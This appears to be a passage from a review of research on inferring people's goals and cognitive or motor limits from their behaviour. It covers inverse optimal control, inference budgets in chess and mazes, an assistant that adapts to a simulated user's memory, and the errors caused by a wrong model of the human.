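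Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, developed a version of inverse optimal control for arm movements in which noise grows with the size of the command. They treated the noise as known and inferred the weights given to minimising effort, final speed and final acceleration. On simulated movements, the average error in these weights was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. The error rose to 1.766 when the model left out the growing noise, and to 0.702 when it used constant noise of the right average size instead, so knowing only the average size of the noise may not be enough. The only real movements they analysed came from a rhesus monkey. The fitted model reproduced them convincingly, but this does not show that the inferred weights were right, because the monkey's true weights are unknown.

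*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) shows how a limit can be mistaken for a preference. A simulated agent has to reach a target in a room with one light, and it sees its own position less accurately the further it is from the light. It first moves away from the target towards the light to find out where it is, and then goes to the target. A standard method with no model of what the agent could see inferred that it liked being in the part of the room near the light. The paper's method correctly inferred that the agent had no such liking and attributed the detour to poor vision.

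Straub and colleagues also tested how accurately their method recovers known parameters. The median error was 11 per cent in a reaching task and 31 per cent in a navigation task, compared with 93 and 199 per cent for the standard method. In all these tests, the simulated agents came from the same kind of model that the method assumes. The method represents each belief as a single Gaussian, so it would probably fail for someone who thinks their keys are either in the kitchen or in the car.

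Some evidence comes from experiments in which people follow a moving target with a computer mouse, and researchers use the errors to measure how well they see it. Earlier analyses treated the mouse position as a direct report of where the person saw the target, and made people's vision look worse than conventional tests did. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, compared four models. The simplest has only visual noise. The second adds motor noise, the third a dislike of effort, and the fourth a possibly mistaken belief about how the target moves. In data from three published experiments, a model with these additions explained people's tracking much better than the model with only visual noise.

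Conventional vision tests also provide a separate check on the inferred limit. Straub and Rothkopf (2024) report in *Correction* that their code had multiplied the conventional measurements by √2 instead of dividing by it, which made them twice as large as they should have been. In one corrected comparison, the visual noise inferred from tracking is 2.39 times the conventional value; the faulty code would have given about 1.2. The researchers say their conclusions did not change qualitatively, and the error does not affect how well the models explain the tracking. But the corrected figure is a reason not to treat the inferred noise as an exact measurement of a person's eyesight.

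If the method separates the causes of behaviour, it could be useful in medicine. *Study protocol TransTAM* proposes it for research on emotional disorders, and notes that physical effort feels more burdensome to people with major depression. A person might move slowly for that reason or because their hand is less precise, and the two causes might need different treatments.

### How long did they think?

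Jacob and colleagues infer a limit on a person's planning. They assume that the person plans by running a search that can stop at any time, and they call the number of steps the inference budget. They compute what the person would do under each possible budget. They then find the mixture of budgets, and if necessary the reward, that makes the observed actions most probable. Trying many budgets takes little computation, because a 20-step search also produces the results for 1 to 19 steps.

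They tested the method on simulated agents in mazes and on two sets of human data. The table shows how often each model predicted correctly.

| Task | What the model predicts | Inference budget | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, simulated agents | Next step | 44% | 20% |
| Describing a colour, players grouped by skill | Colour the speaker meant | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Describing a colour, rounds grouped by difficulty | Colour the speaker meant | 82.7% | 83.5% |
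| Chess, players grouped by rating | Next move | 44.17% | 43.77% |

The model's large advantage in the maze is weak evidence about people, because the simulated agents had the kind of limit that the model assumes. On human data the two models are about equally accurate. The colour game is the human test closest to inferring what somebody wants. One player describes one of three colours so that another player can pick it out, and the model has to infer which one the speaker meant. A model that took every description literally, with no reasoning about the other player, was already right 83.3 per cent of the time, so a better account of people's limits could add little. The comparison model was Boltzmann choice for mazes and colours, and a search with a different adjustable setting for chess.

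The inferred budgets are more informative than the accuracy figures. Stronger chess players had larger budgets, as did people facing stronger opponents and people playing under longer time limits. The model was not given the time limits, so their link with budget size suggests that the budget measures something real about the players' thinking. But the chess study assumed that every player wanted to win. It shows that a machine can infer a limit when it is given the goal, which is easier than inferring both.

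### An assistant for forgetful users

In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) inferred a simulated user's memory limit and used it to decide how to help. The user walks through a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom, such as a ball, shows which arm of the T holds the reward. At every step, each of the user's memories of seeing the object has a probability θ of vanishing. The user then acts as well as possible on what it still remembers.

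Reinforcement learning produced recognisably different behaviour for different values of θ. With perfect memory, the user looked once and went straight to the right arm. With θ = 0.4, the user stayed to look several times. Repeated looking helps because a single memory survives three steps only 22 per cent of the time, whereas at least one of three survives 52 per cent of the time. With θ = 0.7, the user sometimes forgot on the way and went back to check. With θ = 1, the user guessed without looking.

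The assistant observes these actions and keeps a weighted set of guesses about θ. For each value of θ, it also keeps guesses about what the user currently remembers. It gives more weight to guesses under which the latest action was likely. After 100 steps, the average estimate of θ was within 0.01 of the true value. In one example, θ values of 0.4 and 0.6 were hard to tell apart at first because they lead to similar actions.

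The assistant could do nothing, remind the user of the object for a small penalty, or tell the user where to go for a larger one. It learned to leave users with good memories alone and to give moderately forgetful users reminders and some directions. It gave mainly directions to users with almost no memory, because they would forget a reminder at once. It gave much of this help just before the user had to choose an arm.

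The assistant already had the reward's location and the user's goal of reaching it, so it had to infer only the user's memory. Real users may also differ in how much they care. Someone who is in a hurry or does not value the reward might guess without looking, like the user with no memory, and the assistant would infer that they were forgetful. Zhu and colleagues have so far tested the assistant only on simulated users whose memory exactly matches its model.

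### The damage done by a wrong model

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and tried to infer their rewards. They used simulations because nobody can check an inference against a real person's reward. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice could give a worse result than keeping the initial guess. For example, a simulated person who planned at most four steps ahead went to a nearby reward because the other one was more than four steps away. A machine assuming Boltzmann choice inferred that the distant reward was not worth much more to that person.

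Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann choice. This is encouraging for models with stated limits, since a researcher is more likely to know that a person's memory fades than exactly how fast.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever the reward. The machine typically gave the true reward a probability of 25 per cent, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough, and merged normally otherwise. With this driver, the probability rose to 50 per cent, provided the machine knew how far ahead the driver planned.

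Physical limits can help in the same way. On the 10 mm strip, a person with a scatter of 0.5 mm should aim between 5.02 and 5.08 mm whether the penalty feels like 1 point or 23, so a machine can learn almost nothing from their aim about how much they mind it. With a scatter of 4 mm, the best aim ranges from 6.1 to 10.1 mm over the same range of penalties.

A person's limits also determine which options they can choose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who could not properly assess a cheaper product and took the one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both products will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, a wrong assumption about the options leads the robot to infer the opposite of the true reward, though other wrong assumptions do much less harm.

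Hong and colleagues asked whether a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They proved that it can when actions vary continuously, as steering does. But their proof changes the person's behaviour only at exactly the actions the machine happened to observe, which is unlikely to occur in practice. Under a further condition, they proved a reassuring limit:

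average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average D(true behaviour‖assumed behaviour)

D is the same measure of distance between behaviours as in the penalty on information, and *c* is larger when actions depend more sharply on the reward. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the largest possible average error in the reward. The condition is roughly that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, further increases in that reward never make it more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

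Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The machine had to infer where the pad was. People did not allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a machine that assumed they were skilled pilots would tend to misjudge the pad's position. The estimate steadily improved as the assumed behaviour was made more like the players'. The data came from real people, but the machine had to infer only a single number, the pad's position, and the "true" behaviour was that of a network trained to copy all 10 players. The test doesn't show how large the errors would be for the many things a person may want in everyday life.

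### People adapt to the helper

To help someone, a machine may need more than a correct estimate of their goals and limits, because the person will change their behaviour in response to what it does. Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta (2023), in *Towards machines that understand people*, argue that a cooperative machine must also predict these changes. They propose using computational rationality, with the machine treating its own actions as part of the person's environment and calculating the person's best policy in that environment.

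In the earlier example, a driver who took three two-second glances at the screen to find a song had a 15 per cent chance of leaving the lane. Suppose a lane-keeping system prevents nine out of ten departures. If the driver's glances stay the same, the risk falls to about 1.5 per cent. But if the driver relies on the system and takes two three-second glances instead, the risk is about 4 per cent. A designer who ignored this change would overestimate how much safer the system makes the car.

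Ho and Griffiths add that people also try to interpret what a machine is doing, so its designer has to consider how they will understand its actions. For example, a car that slows down to let a pedestrian cross helps only if the pedestrian realises why it is slowing.

Experiments support one part of the proposal. In copying tasks run by Gray and colleagues and by Howes, Duggan and colleagues, people changed how much they memorised when the waiting time or reward changed, roughly as these models predict. But in both studies the task stayed the same while people adapted to it, whereas a helper would keep changing its behaviour as it learned about the person.

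None of the studies in this section tested a complete helper of this kind on people. An experimenter could give people Zhu's maze task, measure their memory beforehand, and compare the adaptive assistant with one that gives the same number of reminders at random. The test should run long enough for people to get used to the assistant, because once they expect a reminder, they have less reason to look at the object themselves. An assistant not designed to account for this would treat their reliance on it as a sign of failing memory and give them even more help.
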